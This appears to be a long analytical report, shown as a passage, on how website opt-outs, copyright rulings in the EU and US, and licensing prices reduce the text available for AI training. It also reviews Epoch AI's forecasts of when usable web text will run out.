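- Its operator must let sites opt out of AI summaries.
- Its operator must show owners which of their pages it made available for training.
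- Its operator must show publicly that refusing training does not harm a site's search results.

On 15 September, Cloudflare announced an arrangement with Apple, Google and Microsoft in *Have it both ways* (2026). Cloudflare labels their crawlers "Accountable" and admits them for search even on sites that refuse training.

| Case | July plan | Revised rules |
|---|---|---|
| New site that earns money from ads | Block training crawlers and agents on pages with ads | Set training to "Disallow" if the owner reports earning from ads |
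| Other new sites | No block on pages without ads | No restrictions unless the owner adds them |
| Googlebot, Applebot and Bingbot on sites that refuse training | Block | Admit for search under "Disallow"; shut out under "Block" |

Cloudflare's "Disallow" setting adds a refusal to robots.txt and blocks crawlers used only for training, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon. The stricter "Block" setting now also blocks the crawlers of Google, Apple and Microsoft. Site owners can choose to apply "Block" only to pages with ads.

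Reports differ on the new defaults. PPC Land's August article still listed 15 September as the start date for automatic blocking on pages with ads, and Rijo found that a Cloudflare help page still described the July plan. Lee's post is the better source because Lee states directly that new customers outside the ad-funded group start with no blocks.

For Google, Apple and Microsoft, a refusal under "Disallow" still depends on trust, because their crawlers receive the page and the companies promise not to train on it. Southern (2026) reports in *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot* that Google and Apple already honour training opt-outs, while Bing's support for the robots.txt rule was still pending. Microsoft, whose support is due in early 2027, therefore received the label before it could fully meet the first condition.

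### Who loses the most text

Established developers can still use the text they collected before websites began refusing crawlers. A company that starts crawling now can get some of that text from Common Crawl's old snapshots, but it has no access to its competitors' private archives.

Search companies have another advantage because sites want them to visit. Fewer than 1% of Cloudflare's sites refuse search crawlers, so Google can collect pages from nearly all of them, including pages where Cloudflare blocks the training crawlers of Google's competitors. If Google keeps its promise, it gains no training text from owners who refuse through Google-Extended, but it still gains text from those who block the best-known AI crawlers and overlook that setting.

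Lee and Becker argue that this favours established search companies and encourages newcomers to disguise their crawlers. They also write that Cloudflare blocks unverified bots by default, so an honest newcomer has to be verified before it can collect much from sites that use Cloudflare.

Public archives probably lose the most from blocking. News publishers in IPTC's survey blocked Common Crawl's crawler more often than any other, and universities and non-profit laboratories rarely have another source of comparable size. A Tech Policy Press critique of Cloudflare's default blocking raises the same concern for web archivers and researchers, who had long relied on robots.txt as a shared convention. It also warns about the power one network company gains by deciding who may crawl.

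The companies most likely to build frontier models are among those with the largest archives, so restrictions could widen the gap between frontier models and openly documented ones like Olmo without slowing frontier progress much.

A shared opt-out could make the effects more equal. On 30 October 2026, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI said they would read one common instruction in robots.txt. Kelley, in *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, proposed it to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. Kelley works at Anthropic, which has started to implement it. A site that refuses all training would write:

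```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
```

The top line specifies a purpose instead of a crawler, so the owner no longer needs to know the name of every company's crawler. A new developer that honours the instruction would lose the same text as an established one.

None of the four companies fully honours the instruction yet. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* that Microsoft will start doing so on 1 February 2027 and Google in early 2027. OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* describes the effort as voluntary and promises support "in the coming months". Meta has welcomed the idea without committing to it, according to TechRadar's *Google and Microsoft among those signing up to OpenAI's plan*.

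The instruction also leaves several of the newspaper's problems unsolved. It governs how companies use text, so their crawlers may still fetch every page. TechRadar notes that it does nothing about text they have already collected. According to Sasson (2026) in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*, even an existing wildcard ban does not count as the shared refusal, although the companies will keep their older controls. At Google, using the instruction alone will also remove a site from the sources that Gemini cites, which may discourage owners who want those links.

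### What share of refused text is really lost

No one has measured how much text from sites that refuse crawlers stays out of frontier models' training data, because leading companies do not publish their datasets. Separating text published before a site's refusal from text published after it still allows a rough estimate.

For newer text, the estimate combines three shares:

1. Developers obey about 90% of the rules that apply to their crawlers. This is an assumption, but it fits the tests by Liu and colleagues, in which seven of eight crawlers obeyed.
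2. About 80% of refusing sites name the crawler in question. In IPTC's survey, 38.1% of publishers blocked GPTBot and 49.1% blocked at least one AI crawler, a ratio of 78%.
3. About 90% of the text has no open copy elsewhere. This figure is only an assumption.

Multiplying them gives 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 65%. A developer that keeps its archive loses none of the older text. One that deletes text from every site that now refuses any AI crawler loses about 90% of refused text, old and new, because only the open copies remain. A new entrant that relies on public archives might lack 20% of the older text, though this figure is also an assumption.

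| Developer | Loss if 25% of refused text is newer | Loss if 50% is newer |
|---|---|---|
| Established, keeps old copies | 16% | 33% |
| New entrant using public archives | 31% | 43% |
| Deletes old copies after an opt-out | 90% | 90% |

A forecaster could reasonably assume that a frontier developer that keeps its old copies loses a quarter of refused text. Sites with an opt-out supplied 8% of FineWeb-Edu's tokens, so the loss would be about 2% of the dataset. The share of refused text lost could be anywhere from 10% to 90%, mainly because outsiders cannot see whether companies apply new opt-outs to old text. That share will rise over time as more of the refused text is newer than the refusal. For articles that refusing sites publish from now on, 65% is a better estimate of the share lost.

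## What do opt-out laws, court rulings and licences add?

Copyright law determines whether a developer who ignores an opt-out risks a lawsuit. Developers copy text when they collect it and again when they train on it, and copying a protected work normally requires the owner's permission. Countries have dealt with this in three ways, which leave developers with very different amounts of text.

The European Union lets developers copy text unless the owner opts out. Sites without an opt-out supplied about 92% of the tokens in FineWeb-Edu.

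The United States has no copyright rule written for AI training. Developers there rely on fair use, a defence that excuses some copying without permission. Judges weigh several factors, including the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original. An owner's objection does not settle the question, so if courts accept the defence, developers may use even text whose owner has objected. Developers may owe money to owners who never objected if courts reject it.

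The strictest approach requires permission for every protected work. Developers then can't use a work if its owner has said nothing, so they would have to find and pay millions of owners, or use only openly licensed works and works whose copyright has expired.

In *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief funded by Meta, Biga (2026) calls the choice of rules a trade-off, because easier access for developers means less money for copyright owners. He favours the European approach over requiring developers to get permission, but accepts that it gives up some of the economic gains of unrestricted training. He also points out that copyright still applies to what a model produces, so owners keep some protection even where training is unrestricted.

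### What counts as an objection in the EU

The European rule is Article 4 of the 2019 directive on copyright in the digital single market. It permits text and data mining, which means automated analysis of text to find patterns, on three conditions:

1. The developer must have lawful access to the text.
2. The developer may keep copies only for as long as the mining requires.
3. The owner must not have expressly reserved the right to mine the text. For text on the public web, the objection should be machine-readable.

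A separate exception covers scientific research by universities and similar bodies, and owners cannot opt out of that one.

The directive predates ChatGPT, and lawyers have disputed whether "mining" includes training a language model. The first generative AI case to reach the EU's Court of Justice may settle this. The Hungarian publisher Like Company sued Google over its Gemini chatbot, and the court's adviser gave his opinion on 3 November 2026 (Szpunar, 2026, *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*). He considers the questions about training hypothetical because nothing shows that Google trained on the publisher's articles. He answers them anyway but reserves the right to refine his views in later cases.

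*EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026) summarises those answers. Training usually falls under Article 4, but developers may not use obviously illegal sources, such as pirate libraries, or bypass technical protection. Szpunar accepts robots.txt, including a rule for Google-Extended, as a valid way to object. He says a sentence in a site's terms of service could also be enough if current crawlers can reliably interpret it. The judges often follow such opinions. They have not set a date for their ruling.

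The opinion's point about terms of service could affect data supply more than anything else in it. Restrictive terms covered about 45% of C4's tokens in April 2024, far more than robots.txt did. Language models can now read legal prose, so a developer would struggle to argue that such terms are unreadable by machines. But judges might not treat a general ban on automated collection as an express objection to data mining.

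In Germany, a photographer sued LAION, a non-profit that compiles image datasets, for downloading a picture from an agency whose terms forbade automated use. In December 2025 the Higher Regional Court in Hamburg ruled for LAION, partly because the photographer had not shown that software could understand such terms in 2021, when LAION made the copy. By that reasoning, the same terms could count as a valid objection to copying done in 2026, if software could understand them by then. The court allowed a further appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

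In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI. It found that the company's models had memorised the lyrics of nine songs, and held that the mining exception does not cover copies that remain inside a model. The decision was open to appeal. If higher courts agree, developers could be liable even for text without an opt-out, though only where a model can reproduce it. By contrast, Bonadio (2026), discussing training in general in *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, argues that it stores statistical patterns rather than protected expression, and that Article 4 would permit it anyway unless the owner had validly opted out.

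### Which signals could become binding

Standards for stating preferences have no legal force of their own. The Internet Engineering Task Force is developing a common vocabulary for such preferences, but according to *terms.txt*, the working group's charter excludes enforcement. Kelley's shared instruction is still an individual proposal to that group. A signal becomes binding in Europe only if a court or regulator accepts it as an objection under Article 4.

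Revera's *EU Court to Consider Lawfulness of AI Training on Copyrighted Works* argues that most content lacks an objection in the required format, which would leave developers free to use it. Whether that is right depends on which formats count. Of about 500 news publishers, IPTC found only nine with a site-wide file in TDMRep, a format designed for objecting to data mining under European law. Two used RSL, which links a robots.txt file to a licence that can include a price. About half banned an AI crawler in robots.txt. If judges follow Szpunar, those existing bans will be enforceable, but if they require a specialised format, nearly all of these publishers will have no valid objection.

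Wham (2026), writing for a technology industry group in *Copyright & AI*, warns that the European Commission may require developers to honour mechanisms that do not work well. He prefers international standards.

Under Article 4, a rights holder must expressly object to opt out, but most Czech opt-outs are content signals that the shop platform Shoptet added to its customers' robots.txt files by default. A developer could argue that a shop owner who never saw the signal has not expressly objected.

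Companies may also stop recognising an opt-out signal. According to Sasson, Microsoft will no longer treat two older page tags, NoArchive and NoCache, as limits on training from March 2027. Microsoft can make that choice alone under a voluntary system, but a judge applying Article 4 could still find that an owner who used those tags had objected to training.

### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act lets regulators enforce objections without waiting for owners to sue. Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to publish a summary of their training content and have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. The policy must include a way to identify and respect Article 4 objections. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine providers a year later.

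Copyright law normally applies where the copying takes place, so a company could try to avoid Article 4 by training in another country. To address this, lawmakers wrote in the act's preamble that any provider selling a model in the EU should follow the copyright policy no matter where it trained the model. A preamble guides interpretation but does not create duties on its own. Szpunar's opinion also treats whether EU law covers training abroad as a separate legal question. Still, a developer that sells one model worldwide has a reason to follow the European rule everywhere, since training a second model for Europe would be expensive.

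A code of practice from July 2025 gives providers a recognised way to show that they comply. Signatories promise that their crawlers will follow robots.txt and other widely adopted signals, and will not bypass paywalls. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it in 2025, while Meta refused and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. These promises mostly concern crawling, so they add little protection for text that companies already hold.

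Owners will also struggle to detect violations. Szpunar suggests that they consult the published training summaries, but under the Commission's template, large providers need to list only the top 10% of the domains they crawled, ranked by amount of content, so a local newspaper may not appear.

Article 4 does not directly address what happens to an old copy when the rightsholder objects later. If a developer lawfully copied an article in 2022 and its publisher opted out in 2025, the developer could argue that the copy was legal when made and is still needed for mining. The publisher could answer that each new training run copies the text again and needs its own exception. Szpunar's analysis supports the publisher, because he treats both training and the steps before it as involving reproduction. Courts have not yet decided this question, which affects far more text than the rules for new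 crawling do.

### What American courts have decided

In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled days apart on language model training. Both sided with the developer on the training itself, but for different reasons.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training Claude on books was fair use because training used them to produce something new. He also approved Anthropic's practice of buying and scanning printed books. But he held that it was not fair use for Anthropic to download more than seven million pirated copies and keep them as a permanent library.

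Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 works, and agreed to destroy the pirated files. Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, reports that the court approved the settlement in July 2026 and calls it a benchmark for training on unlicensed material. That is misleading, because Alsup had already ruled that the training was lawful. The payment shows what it can cost to obtain books illegally. The settlement gives Anthropic no licence for future training and sets no price for text that a developer obtains legally.

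In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the thirteen authors had presented too little evidence of harm to their sales. He warned that other authors might win by showing that AI-written books were flooding the market, an argument now known as market dilution.

The first appeals court ruling on AI training favoured the copyright owner. Ross Intelligence had used summaries of legal points from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' research service, to train a rival search engine. On 29 September 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld an earlier ruling against Ross, as Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) reports. The judges called the dispute an "ordinary copyright case", according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'*.

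Lawyers disagree about how far the decision extends. Madigan (2026), writing for a group that represents copyright owners in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, thinks the court's reasoning threatens companies such as OpenAI. Authors Alliance (2026), in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS*, criticises the court for protecting summaries that may be little more than the only sensible way to state a legal point. The decision binds federal trial courts only in Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands. Ross's product generated no text and competed directly with the service it copied from, so the case is a poor match for a general chatbot.

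Mills reads the ruling more broadly, as rejecting fair use wherever owners license such data or are starting to do so. If other courts adopted that rule, each licence a developer signed would become evidence against its fair use defence, and text could become unavailable for training even if its owner had not opted out.

The next important ruling will come from Judge Sidney Stein in New York, who is handling a dozen or so combined cases against OpenAI and Microsoft. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the parties asked him in September 2026 to decide the fair use question without a trial. On 6 November he accepted 56 briefs from outside groups. Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case* reports that the US government supports the developers. Stein had not ruled by mid-November, and either side could appeal his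 decision. *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026* (Harfield, 2026) reports eight new cases that month.

How OpenAI obtained the articles has also become an issue in this case. *Paywall violation ‘eviscerates’ fair use defense* (Davies and Guaglione, 2026) describes newly unsealed material about paywalls that could strengthen publishers' position in court and in licensing talks. If Stein, like Alsup, treats how the articles were obtained separately from whether training on them was lawful, he could approve training on open pages and still hold OpenAI liable for taking articles from behind a paywall.

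The possible damages are large, though the disputed text is a tiny share of training data. Publishers in the case claim rights in 10.8 million works, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). US law normally sets a minimum of $750 per infringed work for owners who qualify for fixed damages. That would come to $8.1 billion for all the works, but a court could count a whole newspaper issue as one work and reach a much lower figure. If the average article has 1,000 tokens, all 10.8 million contain about 11 billion, or 0.06% of the 18 trillion tokens in the example training run. A developer that feared such damages could drop them all with little effect on the quantity of its training data.

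### The United Kingdom and Japan

Of the major examples, British law comes closest to requiring permission, because its text-mining exception covers only non-commercial research. The government proposed an opt-out system in December 2024 but later abandoned it in favour of licensing, according to Tech Jack Solutions. But the rule has limited reach, and in 2025 Getty Images dropped the training claim from its London case against Stability AI because it lacked evidence that the company had trained its model in the UK. Japan's law is nearly the opposite. Since 2019, Article 30-4 of its Copyright Act has allowed anyone, including companies, to copy works for data analysis unless this would unreasonably harm the owner's interests. Owners have no general right to opt out, but government guidance from 2024 suggests that the exception may not apply when a developer gets round a block on text that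 the owner sells, or plans to sell, as a dataset.

### What licences cost

Developers who can afford a licence can still use closed text, so a forecaster who counts that text as lost overstates the effect of opt-outs on the richest companies. Licences also give owners a reason to close their sites, because developers won't pay for text they can take for free. The number of opt-outs can therefore rise while frontier developers lose access to little text.

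Few companies publish their licensing terms, but the *Wall Street Journal* put News Corp's 2024 agreement with OpenAI at more than $250 million over five years, and the *New York Times*'s 2025 agreement with Amazon at $20–25 million a year. Both agreements also let the AI company show articles in its products, so only part of the money pays for training. Neither agreement has a published word count.

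For other deals, we can estimate a rough price per token. Reuters reported in 2024 that Google would pay Reddit about $60 million a year. Reddit had told investors that its site held over a billion posts and 16 billion comments. If each averages 40 tokens, that is about 700 billion tokens. The publisher HarperCollins agreed a three-year licence at $5,000 per book, with the money split equally between HarperCollins and authors who accepted. A book of 80,000 words has about 100,000 tokens.

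Crawling has no public market price. Since July 2025, Cloudflare has been testing Pay Per Crawl, which lets a site answer a crawler's request with a price. The figure in the table comes from an invented example in *terms.txt*, where training crawlers pay $0.002 per request. If each page holds 1,000 usable tokens, that is $2 per million tokens.

The last column shows what 1.4 trillion tokens would cost at each price. Those tokens are 8% of the 18 trillion in the example run, the same share that opt-outs removed from FineWeb-Edu.

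| Source of the price | Payment | Per million tokens | For 1.4 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example in *terms.txt* | $0.002 per page | $2 | $3 million |
| Google and Reddit | $60 million a year | $90 | $130 million |
| Anthropic settlement | $3,000 per book | $30,000 | $42 billion |
| HarperCollins | $5,000 per book | $50,000 | $70 billion |

The settlement figure is compensation, not a market price, but it is close to the price HarperCollins negotiated. A large developer could license all the refused text at Reddit's price for less than the computing cost of many frontier training runs. No company could afford all of it at book prices, so developers will license selected books and newspapers and do without the rest. They will also compare these prices with the cost of generating text.

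Payment for crawling may reopen less text to AI training than first seemed likely. In July 2026 Cloudflare began changing Pay Per Crawl into a system that pays publishers when their content appears in an answer. A publisher could accept these payments and still refuse to let its content be used for training.

Licensing also favours large companies. *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* warns that a rash decision in the Like Company case could push Europe towards a market in which foreign multinationals rent out AI systems, and still not ensure that creators consent or receive a fair share. A university laboratory that cannot pay $130 million would lose access to text that Google could still use.

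### Three legal scenarios

Forecasts can use three scenarios for how much refused text an established developer loses. All three start from the 8% of FineWeb-Edu tokens that opt-outs covered and assume that a quarter to a half of refused text is newer than the refusal. They leave out any text the developer buys back.

**Voluntary opt-outs.** Developers obey most of the rules that name their crawlers, and keep the data they have already copied. American law would allow this if Judge Stein and the appeals courts accept the fair use defence.

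**Binding opt-outs for new crawling.** Under this rule, developers must honour any machine-readable objection when they collect text, whichever crawler it names. Nearly all newer text covered by an objection then stays out of training data, except for the 10% or so with open copies elsewhere. The AI Act and its code of practice have brought Europe close to this rule.

**If binding opt-outs also covered stored copies**, developers would have to remove opted-out text from their archives before the next training run, as the makers of *Apertus* chose to do. Models already trained would remain in use unless a court ordered otherwise.

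| Scenario | Share of refused text lost | Share of all tokens lost |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | 16–33% | 1.3–2.6% |
| Binding for new crawling | 23–45% | 1.8–3.6% |
| Binding for stored copies too | 90% | 7.2% |

Making opt-outs binding for new crawling removes at most about one more percentage point of an established developer's tokens. Extending them to stored copies at least doubles the loss. The definition of an objection could matter even more. If courts accepted every restrictive clause in terms of service as an objection and applied it to stored copies, the loss from a dataset like C4 could reach about 40%. This case is extreme because judges would have to treat general bans on automated collection as refusals of data mining.

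For a company that sells its models in Europe, the second scenario is the most reasonable starting point for 2027. The third would require a court to rule that later objections cover earlier copies. The Court of Justice is unlikely to do so in the Like Company case if it follows Szpunar and treats the training questions as hypothetical.

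## How much usable text is there, and when would it run out?

Under the legal scenarios for 2027, an established developer loses between 1% and 7% of its text. The effect of that loss depends on how much other text the developer could use instead. Villalobos and colleagues published the best-known estimate in 2022 and revised it in 2024. In the revision, they estimate that the public web holds about 510 trillion tokens, of which roughly a fifth are good enough for training. They project that the largest training runs will need all of that usable text by about 2028, even if developers repeat it several times.

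### Counting the text on the web

The estimate covers the indexed web, the pages that search engines list. Villalobos and colleagues used Google's index as a stand-in and inferred its size from word frequencies. If a word appears on one page in a thousand in a large sample of the web, and Google reports 250 million results for it, the index holds about 250 billion pages. They did this for 100 words of varying frequency and took the median.

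The method relies on Google's result counts, which are unreliable. Google's programming interface gave counts about twice as high as its public search page for the same words, and the researchers used the higher counts. A 2024 article that the paper cites puts the index at 400 billion documents, which is within the researchers' range.

Three quantities then give the number of tokens:

1. The index holds 250 billion pages (95% interval: 100 billion to 1.2 trillion).
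2. An average page in Common Crawl has 7,000 bytes of plain text (6,100 to 8,200).
3. A token takes up about 4 bytes (2 to 5).

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives 438 trillion tokens. The published figure is 510 trillion, with a 95% interval of 130 to 2,100 trillion. It is higher, probably because the researchers simulated many combinations of values, and some of the ranges extend further in one direction than the other. Most of the uncertainty comes from the number of pages.

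The same calculation for Common Crawl, which has about 75 billion distinct addresses, gives 130 trillion tokens. A developer using only Common Crawl would therefore have about a quarter of the text on the indexed web.

As a check, Villalobos and colleagues estimated how much people write. They calculated that internet users uploaded between 180 and 500 trillion tokens in 2024, then scaled this figure by the number of users in each earlier year and added up the results. The total, 3,100 trillion tokens, includes text that search engines cannot reach, such as private posts, so it serves as an upper limit.

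The stock of text grows slowly. Google's index has stayed about the same size for a decade, perhaps because old pages disappear almost as fast as new ones appear. Estimates of the share of links that break each year range from 2% to 16%. The researchers assumed the stock grows by 0% to 10% a year.

Their model does not account for opt-outs. It counts every page that Google indexes, which includes most of the text that sites ask AI developers not to use, because very few sites refuse search crawlers.

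### From raw text to usable text

Villalobos and colleagues adjusted the raw count in two ways, first by removing low-quality text. They relied partly on an experiment with Common Crawl text that ordinary filters had already cut to 20% of its original size. Models did best when trained on only the better half of what remained, and adding the other half gave no benefit over repeating the better half. From this and similar results, Villalobos and colleagues concluded that developers can train on between 10% and 40% of deduplicated web text without a significant loss of performance.

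The second adjustment accounts for developers training on the same text several times. Earlier experiments suggested that this repetition could be worth at most 3 to 15 times as much text. Villalobos and colleagues capped the gain at a factor of five because higher values require very inefficient training.

If 20% of the 510 trillion tokens are of high enough quality to use, and repeating them in training triples their effective number, the effective stock is 510 × 0.2 × 3, or about 306 trillion tokens. Epoch AI, where several of the researchers work, estimates this stock at 300 trillion, with a 90% interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion.

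Only about 100 trillion of the 300 trillion tokens in the effective stock are distinct text. The rest is the estimated value of training on that text more than once. A forecaster who compares the full 300 trillion with a dataset of unrepeated text will overestimate how much text developers have left by a factor of three.

*Olmo 3* offers a rough check on the quality adjustment. About 45% of Common Crawl's pages are in English, so its 130 trillion tokens should include about 59 trillion in English. Keeping 10–40% of those would leave 6–23 trillion. The Allen Institute's web pool was roughly 8 trillion tokens, near the bottom of that range.

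### How fast demand grows

To project demand, Villalobos and colleagues fitted a trend to the training dataset sizes of about 80 language models from 2010 to 2024. The datasets grew by 0.38 orders of magnitude a year (95% interval 0.27 to 0.48), or a factor of 2.4. The largest disclosed datasets in 2024 held around 10 trillion tokens.

The table extends that trend. The last column shows the compute needed to train a model on each dataset at 20 tokens per parameter, the compute-optimal ratio.

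| Year | Largest dataset on trend | Matching compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 10 trillion tokens | 3 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 2025 | 24 trillion | 1.7 × 10^26 |
| 2026 | 58 trillion | 1.0 × 10^27 |
| 2027 | 138 trillion | 5.7 × 10^27 |
| 2028 | 331 trillion | 3.3 × 10^28 |

The trend cannot continue indefinitely because larger datasets need more compute, and chips, electricity and money limit how much compute developers can buy. Villalobos and colleagues therefore made a second projection by converting an existing forecast of each year's largest training run to tokens with the 20-to-1 rule. It stays close to the historical trend until about 2030 and then flattens.

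Their final forecast gives the two projections equal weight. For any dataset size, they averaged the probabilities that the two projections assign to staying below it, rather than averaging the dates. The combined forecast is therefore wider when the projections disagree.

### When demand meets supply

In Epoch AI's median projection, the training dataset overtakes the effective stock of text in 2028, with an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032. A compute-optimal run in 2028 would use about 5 × 10^28 FLOP and 400 trillion tokens. That is more than the headline stock of 300 trillion tokens, partly because the web will have grown by then.

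Overtraining uses up the text sooner. If developers use five times as many tokens per parameter as the rule recommends, they exhaust the stock in 2027, at about 6 × 10^27 FLOP. If they had used a hundred times as many, they would have exhausted it in 2025.

Villalobos and colleagues built a simple economic model to see which of these policies companies might choose. In it, a company divides a fixed amount of compute between training an AI model and running it for customers. Demand rises when the AI model makes fewer errors and falls when the price goes up. If customers care little about price, the company earns the most by training on close to 20 tokens per parameter. The more sensitive they are to price, the more it pays to train a small, cheap model on a lot of text, and under some assumptions a hundredfold ratio is the most profitable.

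The exhaustion date does not depend much on the size of the stock. Because demand grows by a factor of 2.4 a year, halving the stock brings the date forward by only about nine and a half months, and a tenfold error moves it by 2.6 years. This is why the researchers' range for the date spans only six years, even though they are very unsure about the size of the web.

"Running out" here means that a single training run would use the entire stock of text. Later models could reuse that text, and developers could keep improving them by making them larger. Villalobos and colleagues modelled this with the dataset fixed at 300 trillion tokens. Adding parameters gave gains equivalent to up to a hundredfold increase in compute under normal scaling, but required 100 to 1,000 times as much compute. They estimate that progress could continue this way for three to six years, slowing before it levelled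 off.

### Private text, images and video

Developers could also look beyond the public web. The paper estimates several other stocks, all of them roughly.

Social media is the first source. Facebook has about 3 billion users, who write an average of one post and five comments a month. Over ten years, that comes to around 100 trillion tokens. The researchers made similar estimates for Instagram (8 trillion), Twitter (17 trillion) and Reddit (0.6 trillion). They then divided each figure by the platform's share of web traffic to estimate the total for all such platforms. The estimates ranged from 140 trillion tokens, based on Reddit, to 3,000 trillion, based on Facebook, with an average of 760 trillion. Because the highest is about twenty times the lowest, the method can only show the order of magnitude.

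Private messages may hold even more. Meta's apps carried 100 billion messages a day in 2020, which the paper converts to 165 trillion tokens a year. That is probably too low, because it counts an average message of 5.66 words as 4.5 tokens. At the paper's own rate of 0.8 words per token, the average message would be about 7 tokens and the total nearly 260 trillion a year. For email, the researchers assumed that one message in ten is unique and estimated about 625 trillion tokens a year.

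Adding text from social media platforms and private messages would raise the total stock to about 3,000 trillion tokens and delay exhaustion by roughly a year and a half. Villalobos and colleagues doubt that developers will use that much. Training on private messages would seriously violate users' privacy and would probably lead to lawsuits. Social media text is also likely to be lower in quality than ordinary web text, and it is split among competing companies.

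The last objection is weaker for a company like Meta, which owns several of the largest platforms and builds AI models. But encryption prevents it from reading most WhatsApp messages, so the text it can use is mainly posts and comments.

To compare images with text, the researchers counted each image as 30 tokens. One study suggested at least three, while image models often use hundreds. People take a couple of trillion photos a year, so ten years of photos come to around 300 trillion tokens. This estimate is generous, because many of those photos never appear on the public web.

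The paper counts each second of video as one image, or 30 tokens. Users upload about a trillion seconds of video to YouTube each year, and YouTube accounts for 7% of internet traffic. From these figures, the paper estimates that all video amounts to 1,350 trillion tokens. Its stated inputs actually give about 4,000 trillion, because ten years of uploads at that rate come to 300 trillion tokens for YouTube alone, while the paper uses 100 trillion. However, most of the useful information in a video may be in the speech, which the researchers put at no more than 4 to 5 tokens a second. Counting only speech would cut either total to a sixth or less.

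Villalobos and colleagues concluded that existing images and video would not prevent a shortage, but new video is much easier to produce than new text. If every image sensor made in 2020 recorded for a year, they would produce about a thousand times as much video as is now on the web. Ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, and their wages would total hundreds of billions of dollars. Scientific instruments produce even more data, but much of it is repetitive, and it's unclear how much a language model would learn from it.

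### How the forecasts have held up

According to Epoch AI, the 2022 version of the paper predicted that developers would run out of high-quality text by 2024. PBS's *AI gold rush for chatbot training data could run out* gives the date as 2026, which may be the outer end of the same forecast. Judged by the 2024 date, the prediction was wrong. Meta trained Llama 3 that year on 15 trillion tokens, more than the 10 trillion the 2022 version counted as the entire high-quality stock.

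Epoch AI gives two reasons for the change. Its researchers had assumed that about half of all high-quality text came from curated collections such as books and scientific papers, which are small. Later experiments showed that carefully filtered web pages could produce better models than curated text, which increased the estimated stock fivefold. Other experiments showed that models could train on the same text several times with little harm, which multiplied the estimate by another two to five.

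Together, these changes made the stock 10 to 25 times larger. With demand growing by a factor of 2.4 a year, that delays the date when text runs out by 2.6 to 3.7 years, which accounts for most of the forecast's move from 2024 to 2028. The forecast moved because developers had learned to use more of the web, which had itself barely changed. The 2028 date could move again for the same reason.

Better curation has continued to make training more efficient. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public datasets and training methods of each year from 2019 to 2025. Improvements in the data cut the compute needed for a given test score by a factor of 12, compared with 3.7 for improvements in the models. The largest runs used only 10^19 FLOP and the tests were fairly easy, so the ratio may differ at the frontier. Still, the result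 suggests that counting tokens leaves out much of what developers gain from data.

The median date in the 2024 forecast has not arrived, so the only check available is whether datasets have grown as it projected. Its trend put the largest training dataset of 2025 at about 24 trillion tokens. Alibaba reported 36 trillion for its Qwen3 models that year, and Meta reported more than 30 trillion for Llama 4. Both exceed the trend, but Alibaba's total includes synthetic text and Meta's includes images and video, so each contained less human-written text than its total. Kimi K2, also from 2025, used 15.5 trillion.

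For 2026 the trend implies 58 trillion tokens, but there is less evidence to check this against. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* was trained on far fewer, 20.7 trillion, but it is not one of the largest models, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish their dataset sizes. Space War's *Training compute for notable AI models is doubling roughly every five months* (2026) reports a faster trend from Stanford's 2025 AI Index, in which datasets double every eight months. At that rate, datasets would grow by a factor of 2.8 a year and reach about 80 trillion tokens in 2026. No disclosed dataset is close to that size. The scenario with hundredfold overtraining required 300 trillion tokens in 2025, and no model disclosed that year used that many.

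Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, published in September 2025, says developers could plausibly exhaust general-purpose public text before 2027, at the early end of Epoch's 2024 range. Epoch still expects synthetic data and other media to make up the shortfall until 2030. The 2024 paper concluded that there was too little image and video data to prevent a shortage, so the newer forecast depends mostly on synthetic data.

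### What the models of 2026 imply

Training compute is another way to estimate how much text developers now need, and companies disclose it slightly more often than dataset sizes. By this measure, the largest runs have kept up with the forecast. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and puts xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a *New York Times* figure of nearly 10^27 calculations for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which almost exactly matches the trend in the table for the largest run of 2026.

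Anthropic's models are far below that level. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong discussion, backslashN (2026) notes that many of the models used considerably less, and that the figure includes training after pretraining.

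Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may be exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in that discussion, thinks they probably exceeded 10^26 FLOP, so the figure is a better guide to a typical frontier model than to Anthropic's biggest run.

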